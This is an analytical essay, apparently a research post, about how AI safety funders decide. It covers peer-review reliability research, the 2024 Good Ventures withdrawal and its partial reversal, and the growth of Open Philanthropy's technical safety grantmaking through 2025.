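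The order of decisions matters too. In the model, if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else follows. Coefficient has more grant staff than any other AI safety funder, so a small funder that hears Coefficient has refused a grant might sensibly trust Coefficient's judgment over its own impression. An outsider would then learn nothing from the small funder's refusal.

But I would not assume that AI safety funding works this way. Grantmakers can ask one another for reasons, whereas people in the model see only decisions. When people can also see the clues behind earlier decisions, enough contrary evidence eventually changes their minds. Some funders also look for what others have left out. SFF's evaluators, for example, back groups that seem good and underfunded, which is nearly the opposite of copying. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues,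 2024), a review of thirty years of research, notes that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on the information of the first few people. In the 1992 model, a public clue slightly weaker than one person's private clue can break a cascade. With clues that are right 75 percent of the time, ten public clues per 1,000 people raise the chance of ending on the right answer from 81 to 98 percent. A published evaluation of an agenda could therefore be more useful than another silent refusal. If funders suddenly backed a long-unfunded agenda after one modest result, the earlier refusals might have contained few independent judgments, but larger budgets or a real change in the agenda's prospects could also explain the change.

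### How reliable one refusal is

In the example, a funder declines 40 percent of good agendas and 90 percent of poor ones. Research on grant review in other fields gives some idea of whether those rates are realistic.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Hamilton (2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

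Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more without making the outcome more consistent across panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. A grant team may therefore reach a firm consensus that a second team, given the same proposals, would not share.

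These results probably make reviewers look worse than they are. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, caution against taking the finding of zero agreement at face value, because the applications were all of top quality. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications, so it tends to be low when the applications hardly differ. According to *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, earlier studies found reliabilities between 0 and 0.50 for several reviewers combined, but several of those studies covered only a narrow range of applications. With the full range, reliability was 0.6 or more.

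Reviewers also agree more about bad applications than about good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. So if a rejected agenda has obvious flaws, other reviewers would probably have rejected it too, but if it narrowly missed funding, they could easily have approved it.

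*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, used 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, with predictions and methods fixed before the analysis. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

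To compare this with the example, suppose that true quality is the average of very many reviews, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the best 30 percent of proposals are good. A single reviewer with a reliability of 0.25 who declined three quarters of all proposals would refuse 54 percent of the good ones and 84 percent of the poor ones. One such refusal lowers the chance that a proposal is good from 30 percent to about 22 percent. Lowering it to 16 percent, as in the example, would require a reliability of about 0.58, roughly that of four typical Norwegian reviews combined. The example therefore overstates how much a refusal should lower our estimate when the decision depends on one person, but is about right when a funder combines several opinions. If reviewers share a bias, all these figures make them look more accurate than they are, because the average of many reviews would contain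 the bias too.

By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European Union grant scheme, reports very high agreement among expert reviewers. But close scores don't always mean that reviewers can tell applications apart. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements and also the lowest reliability, because its scores bunched together. The European proposals were generally strong, so their scores may have bunched together too.

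In Norway, correcting the scores for each reviewer's general strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. An agenda that always goes to the same specialist at the same funder therefore depends on how that one person judges it, even if the specialist is no stricter than anyone else.

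### How reviewers treat novel work

Random disagreement would affect all agendas alike, but a bias against some kinds of work would not. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias in a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

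The most novel proposal had an expected score 2.7 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than the least novel, after controlling for the applicant's record and the features of the proposal. This estimate uses only the 689 pairs for which the controls were available. A little novelty raised scores, and the fall came mainly in the most novel fifth.

Evaluators were also harder on work close to their own, and the closest gave scores about one point lower than the most distant. Because evaluators were assigned at random, we can attribute this gap to their expertise rather than to the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts see more of a proposal's problems. An agenda reviewed by a funder's specialist might therefore face a tougher examination than one reviewed by a generalist.

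Suppose a funder marks down novelty in this way, and declines 60 percent of good novel agendas instead of 40 percent. Its refusal then lowers the probability that a novel agenda is good from 30 percent to 22 percent, rather than to 16 percent. Adding funders would help less than the formula for independent judges suggests, because a dislike of novelty shared by most reviewers would make their errors correlated. Those errors would most affect unusual agendas, for which outsiders have the fewest other sources of judgment.

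But novel proposals may really be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule this out, since they could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was. If most unusual ideas fail, low scores for them are partly correct, and a funder who refuses them is not necessarily biased.

### Specialists with private information

A defender of the existing funders could fairly object that AI safety grantmakers know much more than these reviewers did. An academic reviewer mostly reads a written application, while a Coefficient grantmaker may investigate for months and learn things that no one can publish. If such a funder declined 95 percent of poor agendas but only 10 percent of good ones, one refusal would lower the probability that an agenda is good from 30 percent to about 4 percent. That is almost as much evidence as three independent refusals from the funder in the first example.

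Research on grant review gives this objection some support. In the medical school study, rankings by the closest experts seemed more meaningful than the averages of larger, less expert groups, especially among the best proposals. In Norway, reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed 6 percent less than ordinary panel members. But reviews by subject specialists had 15 percent more disagreement, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted less. They suggest that specialists may be more aware of questions on which informed people differ. Two well-informed grantmakers could then reach opposite decisions, each for good reasons, and an agenda reviewed by only one of them would get only one of those decisions.

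Private information also tends to be about people, so it is often better evidence about a project than about its agenda. The most direct way to test grantmakers' reliability is to give the same proposals to two independent teams and compare the results, but this is usually expensive. I know of no AI safety funder that has published such a test.

### Agreement that comes from the truth

Funders might also agree because they are right. The ρ in the formula is the correlation between their errors, the agreement that remains among agendas of equal quality. Outsiders instead observe how often funders reach the same decision.

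In the first example, the decisions of two independent funders have a correlation of 0.28 because both respond to the quality of the agenda. For two independent funders as accurate as the specialist above, the correlation is 0.72. Someone who put 0.72 into the formula would count five such funders as 1.3. Agreement among funders therefore does not by itself show that they share a bias, or that a refusal by all of them is no stronger evidence than a refusal by one.

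Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of why experts agree. In one experiment they cite, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast annual advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and studies of medical judgment and economic modelling have found higher values. Experts often have the same data and similar training, and either can lead them to the same conclusion, whether it is right or wrong.

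In the model, random error makes experts agree less. So when funders disagree, they may be thinking independently, or they may just be inconsistent. AI safety funders have many reasons to agree. They talk to one another, several donors use the same adviser, and they read much of the same research. To find out how much of their agreement is shared error, we would have to know which agendas were good. That is hard even in medicine. Boudreau and colleagues designed their study to avoid the question, because a proposal's true quality is often unclear even after the research is done.

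## What funders say, and how far their reasons can be trusted

Funders sometimes explain why they don't fund certain work. Outsiders can't tell from the lack of a grant whether anyone judged the work itself, but a believable explanation can show this. One of the fullest public explanations in AI safety came in 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several areas and Moskovitz answered critics at length.

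### What Good Ventures announced

Good Ventures said that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", or areas within a larger programme. These accounted for less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of any one programme. It also said that, by default, it would not enter new causes in the near term.

Good Ventures said it made the decision because it had expanded too fast. Each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted a manageable number of strategies in which they felt "more bought in". It added that it had made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It thought it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them on.

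This statement mixes two reasons. Leaders can run short of time however valuable an area is. But leaders who aren't bought in to an area may doubt its value, which is a judgment of the work even if they don't state it as one.

Berger posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum as *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He apologised to grantees for the surprise and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. He also said that Good Ventures would not fund research on digital minds (digital sentience and the moral status of AI systems), which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. He invited other donors interested in the subject to get in touch.

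When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective, Berger replied that staff would face somewhat more constraints, and that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits. So in the case of digital minds, we know both that Open Philanthropy was interested and that Good Ventures refused, which outsiders can rarely establish.

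Neither organisation's announcement listed all the areas. Readers pieced together a partial list that included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Groups close to the rationality community lost support too.

Five percent of a very large donor's grants can be a lot of money to its recipients. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, estimated that Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice. Five percent of that is $30 million, as much as Macroscopic gave to AI safety in 2025, though some of the money Good Ventures withdrew had gone to animal welfare.

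### Moskovitz's own account

Moskovitz replied to many of the comments under Berger's post. He has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, and he may not have written every anonymous comment there. The ones described here are recognisable as his from the replies to them or from what he wrote about his own giving.

He wrote that money was not his main constraint, and that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". Every area he funded took some of his energy, and he found this harder to justify where he lacked conviction. His example was insect welfare, as opposed to the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about it for a long time and was still not convinced, though he could imagine being convinced. He wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over.

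According to Moskovitz, the cuts were in areas that combined low conviction with the greatest potential for pain. He had first tried to avoid only the individual grants that would cause trouble, but he couldn't predict them well enough, so he gave up whole areas. He also wrote that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. He preferred to forgo some value rather than keep feeling responsible for a community he disagreed with, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

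Habryka sees this as a common problem for rich donors. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Manifund's founder, he says people who consider starting a foundation imagine hiring someone on the open market, then ask themselves who they would trust with most of their fortune.

One reader suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent grantmaker and let it take the blame for unusual grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he cited a 2019 Good Ventures grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city still blamed Moskovitz. A public clarification helped only a little.

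### Whether reputation drove the choice

Habryka's best guess was that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He thought that Tuna and Moskovitz didn't consider these areas valuable, and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also suspected that they wanted to avoid work that could hurt their reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might harm them otherwise. Lightcone had lost most of its chances of funding from Open Philanthropy, so he had a stake in the argument, but he also knew that funder well.

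Moskovitz replied that he generally believed all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He then seemed to confirm Habryka's point about reputation and weirdness, but later withdrew that passage because he thought readers had misunderstood what he was affirming. Elsewhere in the thread, he said he had meant a wider set of downsides, which people kept reducing to public relations. Habryka said that he, too, had meant more than public relations. The withdrawn passage is therefore poor evidence that reputation drove the choice, though Moskovitz didn't deny that it played some part.

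Concern for reputation alone does not easily explain which areas Good Ventures dropped. A commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press about effective altruism had been about work that Good Ventures was still funding, especially work on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that the bad press would continue, but thought that funding fewer areas would still reduce it.

In a later podcast, Habryka went further, saying that a project now had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode in response but sent a written reply. Berger's original post supports part of Habryka's claim, since Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited time. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's report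 of a chilling effect, though he hadn't intended one.

If staff stopped proposing borderline projects, the withdrawal was larger than Good Ventures' figure of 5 percent. That figure covers grants in the areas Good Ventures was leaving. It can't include grants that nobody proposed afterwards, or areas such as digital minds that Open Philanthropy had hoped to enter.

### The reversal of October 2025

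On 1 October 2025 Berger added an update to *An update from Good Ventures*, saying that Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a couple of smaller areas such as futurism, case by case. Berger didn't think this would change much in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors.

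He gave no reason for the change, but several are possible. Longview, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic had already announced a joint programme that May, in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025). The announcement noted that 22 of the 123 pages in the document accompanying Anthropic's Claude 4 models concerned their possible moral status. So by October the subject looked less eccentric, and other funders were helping to explain and defend it. Moskovitz had written in 2024 that sharing this work would reduce the burden on him. He may also have had more time by then, or have changed his mind about the value of the research.

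The reversal makes it unlikely that Good Ventures had rejected digital minds research in 2024 as worthless. It could have held that view and changed its mind within a year or so, but Moskovitz wrote at the time that he saw digital minds as within the circle of moral concern and hoped someone else would fund the research. The reversal is much weaker evidence about whether time or reputation mattered more in 2024, since we would expect a return under either explanation once the subject became easier to defend.

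The areas that didn't reopen are a little more informative. Berger's update doesn't mention insects, an area where Moskovitz had admitted to low conviction. This is weak evidence that conviction mattered as well as time, because neither the original cuts nor the new openings came with a complete list.

Moskovitz's relations with Habryka also changed. In 2024 he wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community. By the summer of 2026, according to Manifund, he was one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, which Habryka had announced. This doesn't mean that he would now fund Lightcone's other work, but his 2024 decision was not entirely permanent.

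### Money or projects: the case of right-of-centre AI policy

The withdrawal led to a second dispute, over AI policy groups on the American right. Habryka had claimed that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Responding after the US election of November 2024, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, but said the limits were fuzzy, might shift, and were far narrower than Habryka claimed. Good Ventures was also funding work that engaged with Republicans, such as a fellowship programme that places people in policy jobs.

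Muehlhauser didn't think Good Ventures' reluctance should affect people's plans much, because there was no shortage of money. His team had looked for right-of-centre projects for years and found only a few that met its standards. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work, and he said Open Philanthropy had consistently found funding for it.

Habryka replied that a donor's known reluctance discourages people from starting projects at all. He estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said the estimate was wrong, including for his own team, and Habryka accepted that he had much less insight into AI governance than into other areas. But Muehlhauser had written that the other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. A founder therefore couldn't count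 on them to replace Good Ventures.

Both men could be right. Suppose 12 people could each start a good conservative AI policy group, but would leave their jobs to do it only if the chance of funding was at least 50 percent. If Good Ventures is open to the work, the chance is 60 percent and all 12 apply. If it is closed, the chance falls to 30 percent and nobody applies. The adviser is left with money from other donors and no projects to spend it on, and can honestly report that projects are the bottleneck. A shortage of projects is therefore weak evidence that Good Ventures' reluctance did no harm.

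There are other explanations for the shortage. Muehlhauser noted that most people in AI governance were left of centre, as were their networks, which would limit the supply of conservative founders whatever Good Ventures did. Coefficient Giving's calls for founders suggest that good projects are also scarce in areas with no political difficulty. And if conservative projects were already scarce before Good Ventures became reluctant, its reluctance can't be the main cause. Muehlhauser wrote only that Good Ventures had made its view known "some time ago", so outsiders can't tell which came first.

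If Good Ventures' reluctance had been suppressing proposals, more good ones should have arrived after it partly relaxed its position in October 2025. A comparison of proposals before and after that change would have to allow for the growth of AI as a political issue, which would bring in conservative groups anyway.

Money from Moskovitz can be a liability for a conservative group. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, questions the neutrality of groups that work with AI companies on elections. It lists two grants from Coefficient Giving, totalling $976,000, to a think tank that another magazine had described as on the right. The article calls Moskovitz a major Democratic donor and mentions the $38 million he gave to a group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024. A conservative organisation might reasonably prefer another donor, and Good Ventures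 might decline to fund such a group partly for the group's sake.

The same example shows that Coefficient supports at least one think tank that others place on the right. Open Philanthropy also funded a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union in 2021. But grants from before 2024, or for other causes, don't test what Habryka said about AI policy after the withdrawal.

### Testing a stated reason

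An outsider can first ask whether a reason concerns the work or the funder. Open Philanthropy's published review of agent foundations gave reasons about the work, which other researchers could examine and dispute. If a funder declines because its own leaders are tired or overcommitted, the refusal is not evidence about the agenda, but outsiders can hardly check whether that reason is true.

It also matters when the funder gave the reason. Good Ventures cited its leaders' limited time in its first announcement, before anyone had criticised the decision. Moskovitz described the non-financial burdens mostly in reply to critics. People under attack tend to look for explanations that sound better, so reasons given after criticism usually deserve more suspicion. But some of what Moskovitz wrote was awkward for him, including his lack of trust in an organisation he helped to create. He had little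 to gain by inventing that, so it is probably better evidence than the carefully worded announcement.

A reason should also predict which similar grants the funder makes and which it refuses. The table compares four explanations of the 2024 withdrawal with what happened.

| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time and energy | Good Ventures drops areas that take up a lot of attention, and some return later | Digital minds returned in 2025 |
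| Low conviction | It drops the areas its leaders doubt | This fits insects; Moskovitz called the dropped areas valuable in general |
| Reputation alone | It drops the most criticised work first | It kept funding work on AI risk |
| Low conviction combined with potential for trouble | It keeps controversial work it believes in and harmless work it doubts | It kept AI risk and dropped insects |

Moskovitz's combined explanation fits best. But conviction and trouble are both hard to measure from outside, so an explanation that relies on both can be made to fit almost any list of cuts. It would deserve more confidence if Good Ventures had named the areas it found troublesome before making the cuts.

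Finally, an outsider can check whether the funder urges others to pay for what it declines. A funder that thinks work is worthless or harmful has no reason to recommend it to other donors. Good Ventures publicly hoped that others would step in, which required nothing of it. Open Philanthropy did more. Muehlhauser reported that over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations working on global catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy still valued those organisations after Good Ventures withdrew.

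### Grants worth two to five times as much

Good Ventures' adviser, Coefficient Giving, has also estimated the value of the work that Good Ventures leaves to others. In October 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that it could typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the grants that just meet its bar.

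If value per dollar were all that mattered, Good Ventures would move money to the better grants until the gap closed. So if the estimate is right, something other than a low opinion of the work is keeping Good Ventures' money away from it. Coefficient gave several reasons for the gap:

- Some outstanding projects fall outside what Good Ventures is willing to fund.
- Many organisations, especially in policy, need donors who suit their politics or their country. A group working on European policy benefits from European donors, for example.
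- Good Ventures and its adviser have blind spots. Open Philanthropy had been slow to expand its technical safety grants, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making some of its own.
- AI safety as a whole gets too little money. Coefficient estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate risk.

The last of these supports giving to AI safety in general, but it doesn't explain why an outside donor's dollar should do more good than one from Good Ventures. Either donor could pay for ordinary projects in an underfunded field.

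The need for varied donors affects the multiplier in a less obvious way. Many top grantees want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their money, so one outside dollar can allow Good Ventures to add about one more. Suppose a grantee's work does *v* times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The outside dollar does *v* units of good, and so does the dollar it unlocks. But Good Ventures could have spent that second dollar on a marginal grant worth 1 unit, so the gain from the outside dollar is

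*v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

If the work is no better than a marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the matching adds nothing. For the multiplier to be between 2 and 5, *v* must be between 1.5 and 3. A multiplier of 5 could therefore describe a project that is 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants and is short of money only because it needs a second donor. Coefficient doesn't show how it calculated its figure, so we can't tell how much of the range comes from matching.

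The estimate also appeared in an appeal to donors, so Coefficient had an interest in making the opportunities sound attractive. The estimate describes the grants Coefficient recommends, which are presumably the best of those Good Ventures leaves open. The average project that Good Ventures turns down could be far worse. The statement's only example of work outside Good Ventures' scope is conservative policy groups, so an advocate of some other unfunded agenda can't claim that the multiplier applies to it.

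The figure may also be out of date. The day before Coefficient published it, Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider more of the work it had been refusing, which should have narrowed the gap. Coefficient reported in March 2026 that it had more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, and those donors may have taken some of the best opportunities. But Good Ventures' growing budget should lower its bar, which makes the grants it still leaves out look better by comparison.

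### Why most refusals come without reasons

Few decisions get as much public explanation as this one did. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across, and that most guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said it very often turned down work it considered good or important, because another funder suited the work better or the team had other priorities that quarter.

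Funders stay silent partly for lack of time, since a funder that explained every refusal would make fewer grants. Explanations also invite argument. Moskovitz declined to discuss specific decisions because he expected people in effective altruism to use any further detail against him, and chose to be "less legible instead". Some reasons involve doubts about particular people, which a funder can't publish without harming those people. An adviser may also not want to describe its donor's preferences in public, especially when its own staff disagree with them.

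One commenter under Berger's post thought this silence misled people. The commenter had met several people who thought they should divide their own time or money the way Open Philanthropy divided its budget, and wanted Open Philanthropy to say more openly that many of its broad priorities reflected the personal views of its donors and executives.

Other funders mostly give their reasons in advance, as priorities and criteria. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes what Tallinn wants to support. Manifund's summer list includes data centre certification, liability laws and off-switches for AI, along with AI tools that assist human intelligence. Applicants whose work is far from these aims can guess why they were turned down, though the fund's evaluators also use their own judgment.

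Longview's criteria are more detailed. In its *Request for Proposals* on digital minds (2026), Longview said it was less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind with no link to practical questions about AI. That is a judgment about a kind of work, and a philosopher could learn from it without applying. But for its research fellowships, Longview selected people mainly on their promise as researchers and their interest in the subject, and asked about research plans only to help judge those two things. A rejected applicant would therefore learn almost nothing about what Longview thought of the planned research.

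The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish payout reports, but by the summer of 2026 it hadn't posted one in a long time, according to Manifund. Such reports cover only the grants a fund pays out, so rejected applicants would have to guess at the reasons even if the reports were regular.

Habryka had to guess in this way at the reason for a refusal from before the 2024 withdrawal. He had asked Open Philanthropy to help pay for running Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to let more donors fund the field. By his account, after six months of delays it told him that it would fund only his work on LessWrong. It had never asked how much money the other projects needed, and he concluded that it had dismissed them early or never considered them. He also thought Open Philanthropy could reasonably believe that Tallinn was better placed to pay. If that was the reason, the refusal was not a judgment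 on whether the field needed such a programme.

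## Technical safety grants from 2022 to 2026: a shortage of staff and a doubt about value

Technical AI safety research deals with AI systems themselves rather than the policies that govern them. In 2025 Open Philanthropy more than tripled its grants for this research, and its chief executive said it should have expanded them sooner. Good Ventures remained the main donor throughout, but the staff and the way they approved grants changed, so the episode is a rough test, within one funder, of whether a shortage of staff had limited the grants. If the grants grew because more people were looking for projects and assessing them, good work had probably gone unfunded for lack of staff, whereas the earlier restraint may have been reasonable if they grew because the research had become more valuable.

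### An outsider's count

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 post on LessWrong, sorted Open Philanthropy's publicly listed grants for risks from advanced AI by research area, leaving out policy grants. The grants listed for 2024 by then came to $28 million, 68 percent of it for evaluations, which measure what AI models can do. Excluding evaluations, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, 83 percent less than in 2022.

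The author spent a few hours on the count and classified most grants by their names alone, and warned of errors. The projection seems to scale about $9 million from the first ten months up to a full year. The count also leaves out money for training technical researchers, because a separate Open Philanthropy team made many of those grants.

Max Nadeau, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the analysis but said the 2024 figure of $28 million was a modest underestimate, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants weren't on the website yet. He added that the figure wasn't directly comparable with the totals for earlier years.

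Nadeau also defended the evaluations, many of which had come from an open call for them. He thought people might put more effort into safeguards if they could see what models could do. So at least some of the shift away from other research was deliberate.

### Why the totals differ

Insiders later gave higher figures for 2024. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research that year. Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026 puts the figure at $46 million. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) puts the technical team's own grants at $40 million. Rounding may explain part of the gap, and Mendel's figure may leave out technical grants that other teams made. The figure of $168 million for 2024 also covers security and fieldbuilding.

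The outside count was even lower, partly because it stopped in October. Berger explained that the public list also generally omitted grants that other donors funded on Open Philanthropy's advice.

About $25 million of the 2024 money went to benchmarks for AI agents. That leaves $15 million to $25 million for other technical research, rather than $11 million. Even the higher amount would still be at least 60 percent below the post's figure for 2022.

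But the 2022 figure is in doubt. Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, estimated that Open Philanthropy recommended only about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022. Ajeya Cotra was running the technical programme at the time, and by October 2023 she had recommended a similar amount for that year.

| Year | Outside count, without evaluations | Insiders' figures for technical safety |
|---|---|---|
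| 2022 | $62M | About $25M |
| 2023 | $43M | About $25M by October |
| 2024 | $11M (projected) | $40M to $50M |
| 2025 | No figure | $157M |

The two series move in opposite directions. The outside count may include grants that Cotra wouldn't have called technical, but neither source gives enough detail to check. The insiders' figures show no collapse. Giving was low in 2022 and 2023, rose in 2024 largely because of the benchmarks, and then jumped. Excluding evaluations, giving in 2024 was probably about the same as in 2022 or somewhat lower.

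### Berger's two causes

In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly in 2024 and was now "playing catchup". The two main reasons he gave for the slow spending were that it had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and that it had been disappointed with the returns on its earlier technical safety grants. On the second point, he thought it had been too slow to recognise how progress in AI was changing what technical research could achieve.

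The first reason is a shortage of staff. A search for a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety had failed, and Peter Favaloro took over the grants in late 2024 when Cotra moved to other work. The second reason is doubt about the value of the grants, which makes it deliberate deprioritization, although Berger now considered that judgment out of date.

The shortage of staff and the doubt about value could have reinforced each other. A funder that expects little from an area has less reason to hire specialists in it, and with few specialists, it may be slow to notice that the area has become more promising.

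The number of staff does not fully explain the level of technical giving. Cotra noted that giving was considerably lower in the several years before 2022, even though more people worked on it. By about 2021 the programme had a team of three, all of whom left that year. For a while it had no single leader. Cotra began making grants in late 2022 and at first mainly rescued projects that had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

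A larger grantmaking team can't give away much more money if there are few people to fund. According to Coefficient Giving, a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early AI safety work. A shortage of grantmaking staff probably became the bigger constraint only after the field had grown.

There is also some evidence that a shortage of staff wasn't the only limit in 2024. A few months before the 2025 call for proposals, Favaloro agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held back technical grants too much. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding. If there were few such projects, reviewing more proposals might not have achieved much.

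A search for ready projects will miss those that nobody has written up. Researchers had little reason to write them up without an open call, and Cotra had held off on launching one in 2023 because she couldn't have kept up with the applications.

### The 2025 call for proposals

Favaloro's team launched its call in early 2025. Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million over five months, nearly as much as it had given to technical safety in all of 2024. It could spend more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from computing costs to a new research organisation.

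The call listed 21 research areas in five groups:

- **Adversarial machine learning (5 areas):** for example, trying to make AI systems misbehave in spite of their safeguards.
- **Sophisticated misbehaviour (5):** for example, studying whether a model might behave well in training only to pursue other goals later.
- **Model transparency (7):** using what goes on inside a model to understand, monitor or change its behaviour.
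- **Trust from first principles (2):** finding principled ways to predict how a model will behave, without having to understand all its details.
- **Alternative approaches (2):** conceptual research on AI risk, and entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligent systems.

Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three, namely both alternative approaches and the design of more transparent models. It warned that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to identify the most important research. An outsider can't tell whether the high bar for conceptual work reflected doubts about its value or the evaluators' difficulty in judging it.

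Applicants first sent in 300 words and could expect a reply within two weeks. If the team was interested, it asked for a full proposal and aimed to decide within about two months of receiving it. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand for funding, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. It also changed its approval process for this call so the team could move faster.

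The bar for funding partly depended on how busy the staff were. The main deadline was in April, but the team kept considering full proposals into August and September. It warned that it would become more selective as staff moved to other projects. A proposal that would have succeeded in May could therefore fail in September, even if nobody had changed their mind about its value.

Coefficient Giving said the call helped bring its technical safety total for 2025 to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. That is 3.4 times the $46 million it reported for 2024. The multiple would be 3.1 using Berger's figure of $50 million, or 3.9 using Mendel's figure of $40 million.

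The team also expanded its support for established research organisations, sometimes with grants covering several years. The $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI that Longterm Wiki lists for September 2025 covers three years and followed another grant in April. If the 2025 total includes the full $28.7 million, counting only one year's share would reduce the total to about $138 million, still three times the 2024 figure.

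### More staff or better research

Mendel says the technical team tripled its headcount over about a year and roughly tripled its grants. The team thinks the range of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding the best projects, we would expect the extra money to go to weaker ones.

Suppose there are 100 excellent projects and 200 fairly good ones. A team that knows about all of them and can fund 60 will choose only excellent ones. If it triples its grants to 180, it will fund all 100 excellent projects and 80 of the others, so average quality will fall. But if a small team comes across only 60 projects, more or less at random, and funds them all, about 20 will be excellent. With three times the staff, it will find and fund 180, about 60 of them excellent, and average quality will stay the same.

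The steady average could therefore mean that the team had been missing excellent projects, or that it had missed none and better AI models had tripled the number of excellent projects in the meantime. The estimate also deserves some caution, because the team was judging its own recent grants and Mendel was trying to recruit new colleagues.

Coefficient Giving says that by early 2025 better models had made safety experiments more tractable, and that the main limits on the research had become funding and talent rather than a lack of useful approaches. The list of research areas supports this. The models of 2022 would hardly have allowed many experiments on whether models fake good behaviour in training, though work on small simplified models and theories of how networks learn depends much less on recent progress.

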